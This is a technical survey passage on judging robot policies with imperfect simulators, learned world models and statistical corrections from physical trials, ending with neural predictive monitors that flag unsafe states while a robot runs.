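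### When the better design in simulation is worse on robots

Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, report experiments in which an inaccurate simulator ranked designs incorrectly. They compared two programs that design controllers for robot swarms. EvoStick evolves a neural network, while Chocolate assembles a controller from ready-made modules, which leaves Chocolate less freedom to adapt to details of the simulator.

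The programs designed controllers for two kinds of wheeled robot, the small e-puck and the Mercator, about three times its size. The robots had three missions: gathering on a black spot, travelling back and forth between areas, and exploring a grid. The team tested 120 controllers, each once in simulation and once on a group of three physical robots. Both programs' controllers performed well in simulation. On the physical robots, Chocolate's controllers still behaved satisfactorily, but EvoStick's typically failed to reproduce their simulated results.

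EvoStick's controllers scored higher than Chocolate's in simulation on the robots they were designed for, but Chocolate's scored higher when the team moved the controllers to the other kind of robot. Kegeleirs and colleagues attribute this reversal to overfitting, meaning that EvoStick had exploited features of one robot's simulated model that the other robot didn't share. The experiment used one physical run per controller and only three robots in each swarm, so it can't measure the size of the effect precisely, but earlier studies had also found that neural-network controllers lost more performance on real robots than modular ones did.

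The warehouse operator should test the leading designs on the robot before choosing between them. The swarm results also suggest an easy check to do first, running each design in a simulator with slightly different masses, friction and sensor ranges. A design that does much worse after these changes probably relies on details of the original model.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure of whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*. It is the ordinary correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and in reality. A value near 1 means a policy that improves in simulation is likely to improve on the robot, but the two scores can still differ. If every policy's real pass rate were 20 points below its simulated rate, the correlation would be perfect, but a robot that passed at 95% in simulation would pass at only 75% in the warehouse.

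A team can also deliberately make the simulator harsher than reality. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, measured their swarm robots and then gave the simulated ones worse sensors and motors, and larger disturbances. They wanted the simulated robot to be able to make every movement a real one could, so that success in simulation would be evidence of success in reality. In the warehouse, this could mean simulating a braking rate of 0.7 m/s² for a robot that achieves at least 0.8.

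The difficulty is knowing which changes make a test harder. Extra sensor noise might make the simulated warehouse robot stop for people who aren't there. This would make it late at the dock but could also keep it further from real people, so the distance requirement would look easier to meet than it is. This approach also doesn't replace measuring the robot. In the swarm discovery study, far fewer behaviours carried over to the physical robots from the simulator that lacked most of the adjustments.

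### Choosing between a cheap and a detailed simulator

Many teams have both a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to choose between them when searching for failures in automated driving. As in the transferability approach, the model predicts whether the easier-to-run test can be trusted. But SimFusion's model predicts only whether the two simulators will give the same verdict, not how far apart their results will be.

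They tested two driving systems in three situations: a pedestrian crossing the road, another car cutting in, and a lane change on a busy highway. The detailed simulators modelled vehicle physics and produced realistic sensor data. The less detailed ones gave the driving system the exact positions of other road users and simplified the car's motion, so tests ran about 1.8 to 4 times faster.

SimFusion begins by running 592 scenarios, sampled across the three situations, in both simulators and labelling each one "agree" or "disagree". A classifier learns to predict the label from the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. A search program then generates new scenarios to find failures. If the classifier gives a probability of agreement above 0.8, the scenario runs in the faster simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. The result guides the next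 round of the search.

The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, since both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. In most disagreements, the less detailed simulator passed a scenario that the more detailed one failed. This is the more serious error for a safety check because it leads to missed violations.

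Given the same search time, SimFusion found more failures than the alternatives in all three situations. The table shows the average number per search, counting only failures that occurred in the detailed simulator:

| Situation | Detailed simulator alone | Surrogate-assisted search | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 16 | 37 | 44 |

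Averaged over the three, SimFusion found 1.6 times as many failures as surrogate-assisted search and 2.1 times as many as the detailed simulator alone. It also ran 31% fewer detailed simulations than a search that used only the detailed simulator. Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours for the system used in the pedestrian and cut-in tests. Including that time, SimFusion took 62 seconds per failure and surrogate-assisted search took 99. SimFusion's figure spreads the collection time over six searches, so a team that planned only one search would gain less.

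The comparison doesn't show whether predicting agreement is better than predicting the score, because the surrogate used a weak error bound. The surrogate replaced the detailed simulator whenever its predicted interval lay entirely on one side of the pass mark, and the team based the interval's width on the mean absolute error. If the interval extended one mean absolute error on either side of the prediction, and the errors were normally distributed, it would contain the true score only about 58% of the time. A conformal bound would have sent more scenarios to the simulator and might have produced a better search.

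To measure the classifier's contribution, Sorokin and colleagues also tried choosing the simulator at random. SimFusion's lead over random selection was 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. They conclude that the gains come from learning where the detailed simulator is useful. But SimFusion found 44 failures on the highway, which implies about 36 for random selection. That is more than twice the 16 that the detailed simulator found alone, so much of the gain there seems to come from mixing the two simulators.

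SimFusion also missed failures. To estimate how many, the team sampled scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and that SimFusion had never run in the high-fidelity one, then ran them there. In the pedestrian test 20% of the sampled scenarios failed, and in the highway test 16% did. These percentages are shares of the sampled scenarios, not of all failures. Over six searches in the pedestrian test, SimFusion ran about 1,000 scenarios only in the low-fidelity simulator. If nearly all of them passed and the sample was representative, it missed about 200 failures while finding 1,481. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so the uncertainty could be large.

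An error rate of 16% to 20% may be acceptable to a team that wants to find faults faster, but it is far too high for an operator who wants to approve the scenarios that passed. Both driving systems run on real research vehicles, but the evaluation included no physical tests. Its "missed failures" are disagreements with a detailed simulator, and some might not happen on the road.

### Failures that recur in several simulators

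A failure is more convincing if several independently built simulators reproduce it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a lane-keeping test on a 70-metre road with three bends, in which the car stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in two others. The paper therefore introduces MultiSim, a search program that runs each road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car strays far from its lane in both, and by a similar distance.

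The MultiSim study reran a selection of the failures it found in a third simulator that the search had not used. Repeated runs of the same test can give different results, so the study ran each test five times and accepted a failure only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures met this standard, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searched in two simulators separately and then combined the results. The share was 47% for searches in a single simulator, but those failures had to recur in both of the other simulators.

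Requiring every simulator to reproduce a failure is useful for deciding which failures to investigate first, but it can discard real ones. For example, the warehouse robot might fail only in the one simulator that models a load shifting during braking, and the method would discard that failure because the other simulators leave out the shifting load. This could be common, since most of the disagreements in SimFusion were failures that appeared only in the more detailed simulator.

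Agreement among simulators that a robot passes is even weaker evidence. If three warehouse simulators all model the floor as dry, a robot can pass in all of them and still slide into people on a wet floor. A larger ensemble helps only if its simulators have different faults.

### Correcting a simulated pass rate with physical trials

The operator needs some physical trials to estimate how often the real robot meets its specification. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a few physical trials with many simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a method called SureSim.

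Suppose the operator draws 1,000 situations at random from those expected in service, and the robot passes 90% of them in simulation. The operator then draws another 50 situations from the same distribution and runs each one both in the simulator and on the physical robot. In these *paired runs*, the simulated robot passes 46 situations and the physical robot passes 42. The results differ in six situations. Only the simulated robot passes five of these, and only the physical robot passes the other one.

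Let *f* be the simulated result and *Y* the physical result for a situation, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The corrected estimate is

average of *f* over the 1,000 runs + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the 50 pairs

= 0.90 + (0.84 − 0.92) = 0.82

The correction works because the simulator's bias cancels. The expected value of the sum is E[*f*] + E[*Y*] − E[*f*], which equals E[*Y*], the robot's true pass rate. This holds even for a very poor simulator, as long as the paired and unpaired situations come from the same distribution.

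A poor simulator does make the estimate less precise. With *N* unpaired simulated runs and *n* pairs, the standard error is

√(Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*)

The variance of *f* is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The difference *Y* − *f* is −1 in five pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the other 44, so its average square is 6/50 = 0.12. Its mean is −0.08, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error is √(0.09/1000 + 0.1136/50) = 0.049, and the 95% interval is 82% plus or minus about 9.5 percentage points.

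The 50 physical runs alone give 84%, plus or minus about 10 points. Adding the 1,000 simulated runs barely narrows this interval, and the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 57 physical runs. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the interval would be plus or minus 9.3 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

How much simulation helps depends on how well it predicts individual outcomes. In every row of this table, the simulated robot passes 46 of the 50 paired situations and the physical robot passes 42. Only the number of disagreements changes:

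| Disagreements in 50 pairs | 95% interval | Physical runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ± 7.7 points | 86 |
| 6 | ± 9.5 points | 57 |
| 8 | ± 11.0 points | 43 |
| 12 | ± 13.5 points | 28 |

With four disagreements, every situation that the simulated robot fails is also one that the physical robot fails, and simulation is worth 36 extra physical runs. With eight or more, the combined estimate is less precise than the 50 physical runs alone. The reason is that

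Var(*Y* − *f*) = Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*Y*, *f*)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two results vary together. Even with unlimited simulation, the combined estimate beats the physical runs alone only if the covariance is more than half of Var(*f*). A simulator can have nearly the right overall pass rate and still fail this test, because it fails the robot in the wrong situations.

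A learned surrogate can replace the simulator as the source of *f*, as long as the engineer doesn't fit it to the paired runs. But a faster predictor only allows a larger *N*, which here could narrow the interval by at most 0.2 points. The operator would gain more from a surrogate that predicted the robot's individual outcomes better than the simulator does. The same formula can correct a learned judge's count of violations, with the judge's verdict as *f* and a human label as *Y*.

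### What SureSim saved in practice

The calculation above assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which may be inaccurate with few trials. SureSim instead uses a method that is valid for any number of trials and assumes only that the scores lie within known limits. For each possible value of the robot's average score, a program makes imaginary bets on the results. The bets would be fair if that value were correct. For a 90% interval, the program rejects the value if the winnings ever reach ten times the opening stake. The true value has at most a 10% chance of being rejected this way.

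Badithela and colleagues applied this to a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects, built a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and took further objects for simulation from an existing library. A run scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. They tested two policies, one trained on a single object and the other, π0, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on seven. Each test used 60 paired scores:

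| Test | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-object policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the single-object policy with 60 physical trials, 700 additional simulated objects reduced the average width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.160. If width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, physical testing alone would need about 82 trials to match this, so using 60 saves about 27%. Each trial was one object's average score over five physical attempts, so the 60 trials took 300 attempts.

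In the failed case, the simulator's average was still quite accurate, at 0.93 compared with 0.98 in reality. However, the policy almost always succeeded at the three easier positions, and the simulator couldn't predict its rare failures. A warehouse robot that is nearly ready for service would also have few violations left, so simulation could reduce the number of physical trials only if it predicted which situations cause those violations.

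Badithela and colleagues improved the match between paired scores without running more physical trials. They used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and on the physical robot, and replaced each simulated run with the average of 20 runs from starting positions within a 2 cm square. The warehouse engineer could similarly simulate each encounter several times with slightly different walking paths and average the results. If the robot passed in 14 of 20 versions, *f* would be 0.7 rather than a pass or fail, and a physical failure would then differ less from the simulated score than if the simulation had predicted a pass.

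Another way to reduce the effect of a poor simulator is to give its results less weight. In the warehouse example, the best weight would be about 0.60, which would narrow the interval to about 9.0 points either side. But the engineer has to estimate this weight from the same few pairs. In tests on artificial data with a known average, intervals from a method of this kind sometimes contained that average less often than stated, especially when there was a lot of simulated data. SureSim's intervals kept their stated coverage.

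SureSim's guarantee holds only if the extra simulated situations come from the same distribution as the physical ones. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because no large library of matching real and simulated objects exists. In the test with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the additional ones. The average physical score was 0.825, so the corrected estimate was about 0.78. If the additional objects were harder than the real ones, the correction moved the estimate away from the right answer, and the interval does not include a margin for this error. The same would happen in the warehouse if an engineer simulated mostly crowded aisles but ran the physical trials in quiet ones.

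### What vehicle regulation asks of simulation

Vehicle manufacturers must justify using simulation as evidence when they apply for approval. For the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, requires a *credibility assessment* of any simulation tools used for validation. The assessment covers what the tools can do, the risks of using them, how accurately they reproduce real data, and whether their data and algorithms are sound. It also covers the training and experience that users need, and whether the tools suit the system and its intended operating conditions.

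The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or in traffic. Manufacturers must show that the simulation tool is valid for the scenario and how well its results correlate with physical tests. Agreement between two simulators, as in SimFusion's evaluation, would not supply that evidence.

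These rules don't apply to a warehouse robot, but its operator could follow the same approach. If braking in a narrow aisle is part of the safety case, the operator would compare simulated and physical braking in that aisle, at the robot's working speeds and loads. Replacing the simulator with a surrogate would require comparing the two, because evidence that the simulator is accurate doesn't show that the surrogate reproduces its results.

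## Testing a policy inside a learned world model

To reproduce the warehouse in a conventional simulator, an engineer has to build its aisles, shelves and loads and set their physical properties. A learned world model avoids most of this work. It is a video generator trained on recordings of how scenes change when a robot moves, and it predicts the next camera images from the recent ones and the robot's next action. The engineer can give it a photograph of an aisle and run the policy from there. The world model then replaces the physical trial, but its mistakes can look like real footage.

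### The loop, step by step

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests policies for a robot arm inside a learned world model. A run begins with real images from two fixed cameras and one on the arm's wrist. The policy receives camera images, a written instruction and the arm's joint positions, and returns a short series of commands. A program calculates where those commands would move the arm, and the world model generates the next few video frames to match. The policy then chooses its next commands using the newest generated images. After 30 seconds, a learned judge scores the video.

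In this closed loop, each generated image affects the policy's next action, which affects the next image, so errors can build up. World models usually learn to continue real footage, but here they have to continue their own, so a slightly misshapen cup can become unrecognisable a few seconds later. To reduce these errors, Jeon and colleagues trained their model partly on its own imperfect frames and partly on real ones. Leaving out either kind made the wrist-camera video worse. Even with both, objects sometimes fell apart or changed shape once the arm touched them.

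The program that tracks the arm assumes that the arm carries out every command exactly. A similar program for the warehouse robot would assume that the robot slows down as commanded, so the loop would probably miss the extra 0.28 m that worn wheels add to the stopping distance.

The world model in this loop never receives the written instruction. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that text made their world model, HF-WM, follow the robot's actions less closely, because the video could follow the meaning of the words instead. They therefore gave it the same neutral sentence for every robot run. If a warehouse world model received the text "give way to people", it might generate video of a robot giving way regardless of what the policy commanded.

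World models save the operator the work of building scenes and running physical trials, but they don't necessarily save computing time. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 runs in 100 hours of processor time on H100 graphics chips, or about 86 seconds for each 30-second run. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with ten time steps per simulated second generates about ten steps a second on one A100 chip, which is roughly real time.

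### Live policies and recorded actions

Tu and colleagues evaluated HF-WM in open loop, meaning that the policies never saw the images it generated. They used 540 real-world runs, from six policies that had each attempted the same 90 sessions. For each run, HF-WM received the first image and the actions the policy had chosen in reality, and generated the rest of the video.

Replaying actions makes it easier to compare the model with reality, because the generated and real videos should match frame by frame. In a closed loop, the two runs diverge as soon as the policy reacts to a difference between them, and after that only their outcomes can be compared.

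But recorded actions also contain information about the outcome. If a gripper missed a cup in reality, the policy may have reached for it again, and the world model can use this second attempt as evidence that the first one failed. A policy in a closed loop provides no such evidence unless the world model has already generated the miss. Replay also needs a real run for every generated one, so it can test a world model but can't replace trials of a new policy.

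A closed loop can hide other mistakes. If the world model loses track of a person standing in the warehouse aisle, the person may fade from the picture. The policy then receives images of an empty aisle and drives on, and the judge receives a video in which the robot comes near nobody. The error has removed both the reason to brake and the evidence of the violation. If the engineer instead replayed the recorded actions from a real run, the robot would brake in an empty aisle, which would at least look odd. Unfamiliar distortions in the generated images may also make a good policy fail.

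### Measures of agreement

Studies of world models usually run several policies both in the world model and in a reference, and compare the scores. They use three main measures. The first is the correlation across policies, described in the previous section. The second is the average difference between a policy's predicted and actual success rates. The third is the *mean maximum rank violation*, which measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. Studies calculate it by finding, for each policy, the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the world model ranks wrongly against it, then averaging these differences over all the policies.

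HF-WM's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by 2.41 percentage points on average. The rank violation was 0.002, all of it from a single pair of policies. One policy had succeeded in one more real session than the other, a difference of 1/90, or 0.011, but HF-WM predicted a tie. The formula counts that error against only one of the six policies and averages over all six, which gives 0.011/6, or 0.002.

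RoboWorld's results for eight policies were compared with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-world trials. The correlation was 0.989 for a progress score from 0 to 5 and 0.901 for the plain success rate. Davies and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 for PrimeSim, but they compared it with success rates in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, so their figure is not direct evidence about physical robots.

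With so few policies, even these correlations are uncertain. If the policies were a random sample, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.998 for HF-WM. For RoboWorld, the interval would be 0.94 to 0.998 for the progress score and 0.54 to 0.98 for the success rate.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A team choosing between policies needs the right order, but an operator checking a specification needs to know whether one policy meets it. An earlier section gave the case of a simulator that overrates every policy by 20 points and still has a perfect correlation. The correlation also depends on which policies the team compares. In this invented example, a world model makes errors of the same size for two groups of five policies:

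| | A wide range of policies | Policies nearly ready for service |
|---|---|---|
| Real pass rates | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% | 86, 88, 90, 92, 94% |
| Predicted pass rates | 14, 26, 50, 66, 94% | 90, 84, 90, 88, 98% |
| Average difference | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0 | 0.036 |

The world model is equally accurate for both groups, but ranking policies is easy when some hardly ever succeed and others nearly always do. A high correlation over a wide range of success rates is therefore weak evidence that the model can help the warehouse operator, who needs to tell a robot that passes 94% of the time from one that passes 98%.

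RoboWorld's scoring also suits ranking policies better than checking them against a specification. The judge gives 5 for success and 0 for irrelevant behaviour. It gives 3 if the generated object breaks down just as the arm touches it, and 1 if the object vanishes while the arm is approaching. These partial scores are a sensible way to avoid blaming a policy for the world model's faults, and they improved the ranking. However, a run in which the simulated world broke down cannot show whether the policy meets a specification, and a partial score hides that.

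The judge scores each half of the run separately, using one frame per second, and keeps the higher score. This works for a goal that the robot only has to reach once. But the warehouse robot's distance requirement applies throughout the run, so a high score for a safe second half must not replace a low score for a violation in the first.

In about 100 runs that people also scored, the judge's scores averaged around one point higher than theirs. It sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a correlation of 0.989 could occur even if the judge regularly passed failed runs.

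Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft, mines, disaster sites and other places where robots are hard to test. The scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the original RoboArena leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the method could support safe evaluation before deployment in such places. The order of the policies hardly changed when the background did, but the real trials behind the leaderboard took place in ordinary surroundings, so the result can't show whether any policy would work in a mine.

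In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to follow a robot's actions. They added new objects and backgrounds to images of real scenes, ran policies in them, and looked for actions that broke physical or common-sense safety rules. They also compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real runs of eight versions of the policy. Looking for unsafe behaviour is a good use for a world model because a team can try dangerous situations without endangering anyone. If the policy breaks a rule in the simulator, the team knows what to test on the robot. A generated run without a violation is much weaker evidence, because the world model may have failed to reproduce the hazard.

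### Whether the failures match

A policy can fail both on the real robot and in the world model, but for different reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a cloth and drops it, while the robot in the generated video reaches for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures in the success rate, but an engineer who relied on the generated video would try to correct the robot's choice of object when the fault was in its grip.

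Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tests whether world models reproduce the cause, stage and conditions of a policy's failures. Most of the results come from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, where they ran five policies on 20 tasks, 50 times each. They fine-tuned seven world models on footage from that simulator, then started a closed-loop run in each world model from the first image of every reference run. Two general-purpose models judged the videos, and an expert settled their disagreements. Two other experts labelled the type and stage of each failure, and a third settled their differences.

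Robots don't behave identically every time, so some mismatch is unavoidable. To measure it, the team ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time from the same scenes and compared the two sets of results. The table compares this baseline with the world models:

| What the test compares | Seven world models | RoboTwin repeated |
|---|---|---|
| How often each type of failure occurs (average error) | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
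| How often failures occur at each stage (total error, at most 200 points) | 63 to 82 points | 9 points |
| Correlation across policies, by stage of failure | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Which of two similar conditions is worse (best world model for each kind of change) | 59% to 76% correct | 95% to 100% correct |

The benchmark separates planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object or doing steps in the wrong order, from execution failures, such as missing a grasp. The **reason** error is the difference between how often each type occurs in the world model and in the reference, as a share of all runs. Even the best world model had an error of 15.9 points, well above the baseline.

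Experts recorded the first stage at which each run went decisively wrong. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. A team that trusted DreamDojo would have worked on placing blocks when the main problem was grasping the smallest one.

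**Boundary.** The team looked for small changes that turn success into failure. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. Neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 points became candidate pairs, and the team selected 60 of these. They then remeasured the reference success rates with new runs, so that luck in the selection would not inflate the differences.

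In one pair, the robot had to pick up a bottle. The policy always succeeded when the bottle was turned 60 degrees from its original position and always failed at 80 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted a higher success rate at 80 degrees, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across all 60 pairs and seven models, 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the size of the real change. The predictions aren't independent, because all the models were tested on the same pairs, so the figure describes only this set of pairs.

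The selection of pairs also affects that figure. If a world model put the bottle's sharp drop between 40 and 60 degrees, it would predict no change between 60 and 80 and be counted as understating the drop, even though it was only one step off. The benchmark also didn't look for conditions where a world model predicts a sharp drop and the reference has none. The result is therefore good evidence that these models put boundaries in the wrong place, but weaker evidence that they make policies look less sensitive in general. A misplaced boundary is still serious for a safety limit, because a warehouse operator who set a maximum speed by this method could set it too high.

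The success-rate correlations in this study were far lower than those reported for RoboWorld and HF-WM. The best was 0.597, for a model called DW05, and two were negative, while repeating the reference gave 0.942. The studies used different world models and policies, and they also calculated the correlation differently. Zhang and colleagues correlated the five policies' success rates within each task and then averaged over tasks. Jeon and colleagues compared each policy's overall score across many tasks, so a world model could overrate a policy on some tasks, underrate it on others, and still get the overall score about right. The warehouse operator has one task, so the correlation within a task is more relevant.

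Earlier benchmarks had begun to measure more than the final outcome. WMBench, from the *GigaWorld-1* project (2026), compares success on parts of a task. The labels in WorldFailBench record how a part failed, which this comparison does not show.

Zhang and colleagues also tested six of the world models against a physical robot, a G1 humanoid that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The errors in failure types were smaller, averaging 9 to 24 points, but the team did not repeat the physical runs, so it's unclear how much of this was ordinary variation. They also did not test boundaries on the robot. A world model's success on one task didn't carry over to the other. A2World had the highest correlation for failure types in sweeping, at 0.51, but its correlation for collecting clothes was −0.21.

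### Too optimistic or too pessimistic

Like learned judges, world models learn from robot recordings that mostly show successes. The recordings include thousands of examples of a gripper closing on a cup and lifting it, but few of a gripper closing beside it. So if the policy's grasp is slightly off, the model may still generate a scene in which the cup rises. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this over-optimism by giving world models actions that should lead to failure.

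Tu and colleagues compared how well world models followed the robot's actions in successful and failed runs. They used a second program to estimate the actions from the generated video, then measured how far these estimates were from the true actions. For OSCAR, the strongest earlier model they tested, the error was 0.445 on successes and 0.712 on failures. For HF-WM, it was 0.328 and 0.336. They conclude that the earlier models are biased towards successful outcomes. That is plausible, but the successes came from a public data set and the failures from a separate collection, so differences in the recordings may explain part of the gap. Two other models also had almost the same error on successes and failures.

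HF-WM learned to simulate failures without any videos of them. Its training used successful demonstrations with altered actions, such as reopening the gripper halfway through a lift. The model generated several continuations for each altered action. One learned scorer rated how well each video followed the action, and another checked whether it was physically plausible. Before this training, a cup in the generated videos stayed in the air after the gripper let go, but afterwards it fell. Neither score was enough alone. Rewarding only plausibility tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, because a still scene is physically plausible.

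A related error occurs when the scene responds to the command instead of to the robot's movement. For example, a drawer may open even though the generated arm stopped short of it. WorldSimProbe, a benchmark that Davies and colleagues used, tests whether the world model generates a contact when the movement should touch nothing. PrimeSim scored 85.7 on this test, compared with 77.5 for the next best model. It also had the highest score of the six models for reproducing the effects of pushing, pulling and dropping objects, but that score was only 37.1. PrimeSim came second at responding correctly to small changes in an action, with 70.2 against 77.0. This ability would matter most for the warehouse robot, whose margin is 12 cm.

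World models can also be too pessimistic. When Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on tasks from LIBERO, several models predicted failure almost everywhere. In one task, the robot had to put a tin of soup and a tin of tomato sauce in a basket. The three policies failed to grasp the soup in 18% to 36% of reference runs, but in 98% to 100% of DreamDojo's runs. In another task, the robot had to put a book in a holder. Turning the book by another 10 degrees reduced the actual success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted no successes at either angle. Because a world model may be too optimistic on one task and too pessimistic on another, a team can't correct its predictions with a fixed safety margin.

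### Checks before accepting a result

Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse operator a report of 1,000 generated runs in which the robot always kept its distance. The operator should first ask how the supplier measured that distance. A world model produces images, and it may have no record of a person outside the picture. If the only camera faces forwards, a generated run can't show that the robot reversed towards someone. The supplier would need views that cover the robot's whole surroundings, and evidence that distances measured in generated images are accurate to a few centimetres.

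The report should also state how many runs ended without a valid verdict because an object or person vanished, changed shape or passed through something solid. If 50 of the 1,000 runs broke down this way, the operator has valid verdicts for only 950. Dropping the 50 without comment could bias the result, since Jeon and colleagues found that breakdowns happened mainly during contact, when real failures are also likely. The judge also needs to be tested separately on generated video.

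The most useful test starts from real violations. The supplier can stage them with a dummy on wheels, replay the recorded actions in the world model, and count how many of the generated videos also contain a violation. If the world model reproduces all 59 violations in a random sample, the operator can be 95% confident that it reproduces at least 95% of violations of that kind when it receives the right actions. The supplier should then let the policy choose its own actions in the world model, starting from the same images. If the violations appear in replay but not in this closed-loop run, the policy is probably reacting to something in the generated images that wasn't in the real ones, or the real outcome varies from run to run. Repeating some of the physical runs would show which.

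A similar comparison is needed for runs near the limit. With worn wheels, the warehouse robot keeps its distance at 0.5 m/s but not at 1 m/s. The supplier can test both speeds, and several in between, on the robot and in the world model. The intermediate speeds help show whether the world model puts the limit in slightly the wrong place or misses it entirely. Load, aisle width and the person's walking speed need the same tests, because a world model that handles one kind of change well may handle another badly. In the RoboTwin tests, a model called Ctrl-World picked the worse of two object sizes 76% of the time but the worse of two orientations only 36%.

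If the world model passes these tests, the operator can use its verdicts to estimate a pass rate, applying the correction from paired physical runs described in the previous section. The pairs have to come from the policy the operator will deploy. In the LIBERO tests, Ctrl-World estimated failure types best for two versions of a policy, but A2World did best for a third version that differed only in being trained on less data.

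## Predicting violations while the robot is running

A runtime monitor has to raise its alarm early enough for the robot to act on it. At 1.5 m/s the warehouse robot needs 1.13 m to stop. If computing the alarm and applying the brakes takes another 0.2 s, the robot travels a further 0.3 m, so the alarm has to sound while a person standing ahead is still about 1.9 m away. Most encounters at that distance end harmlessly because the robot turns away or slows down anyway, so the monitor has to predict which ones will end in harm.

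### A network that imitates a model checker

A model checker is a program that uses a mathematical description of a system to work out whether any of its possible futures violates a requirement. This usually takes too long to repeat at every moment of a run. In *neural predictive monitoring*, an engineer uses the checker before the run to label many sampled states of the system as safe or unsafe, then trains a neural network to predict the labels, so that the robot only has to run the network.

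*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) explains how the engineer can get labels for different kinds of system. If each state has only one possible future, a single simulation gives the label. If several futures are possible, for example because a person in the aisle might move in different ways, a state is safe only if every future conforms. Checkers can't always determine this, and the tutorial treats undecided states as unsafe. If the futures have probabilities, the engineer simulates many from each state and trains the network to predict a quantile, such as the margin that 95% of them exceed.

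A robot also rarely knows its full state. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) compares two ways of predicting the label from a short history of noisy, incomplete measurements. The end-to-end design predicts the label directly. The two-step design estimates the full states with one network and then classifies them with another. The second network would otherwise learn only from exact states, so a last round of training adjusts both networks together.

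They tested both designs on simulations of six standard systems, with 50,000 training sequences, 8,500 for calibration and 10,000 for testing in each case. These are the two-step results for five of them:

| System | Accuracy | Missed violations that the monitor flagged as doubtful | False alarms that it flagged as doubtful | Share of all predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 98.42% | 81 of 91 | 63 of 66 | 10.0% |
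| Three water tanks | 98.93% | 52 of 56 | 51 of 51 | 10.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 99.24% | 52 of 52 | 24 of 24 | 6.1% |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.68% | 17 of 17 | 15 of 15 | 3.5% |
| Helicopter controller | 99.84% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4.0% |

The flags come from a version of conformal prediction for yes-or-no answers. The program calculates how unusual each possible answer would be compared with the calibration examples. Suppose there are 99 examples, and the network gives "safe" a likelihood of 0.9 and "violation" 0.1. An answer's unusualness score is one minus its likelihood, so "safe" scores 0.1 and "violation" 0.9. If the correct answers to 30 calibration examples scored above 0.1, but only one scored above 0.9, "safe" gets a value of about 0.30 and "violation" at most 0.02. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the program keeps "safe" and discards "violation", because the value for "violation"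 is below 0.05. Keeping both answers would make the prediction ambiguous, and discarding both would mean the situation was unlike those in the calibration set. A small classifier, trained on cases where the network was right or wrong, uses the two values to decide which predictions to flag.

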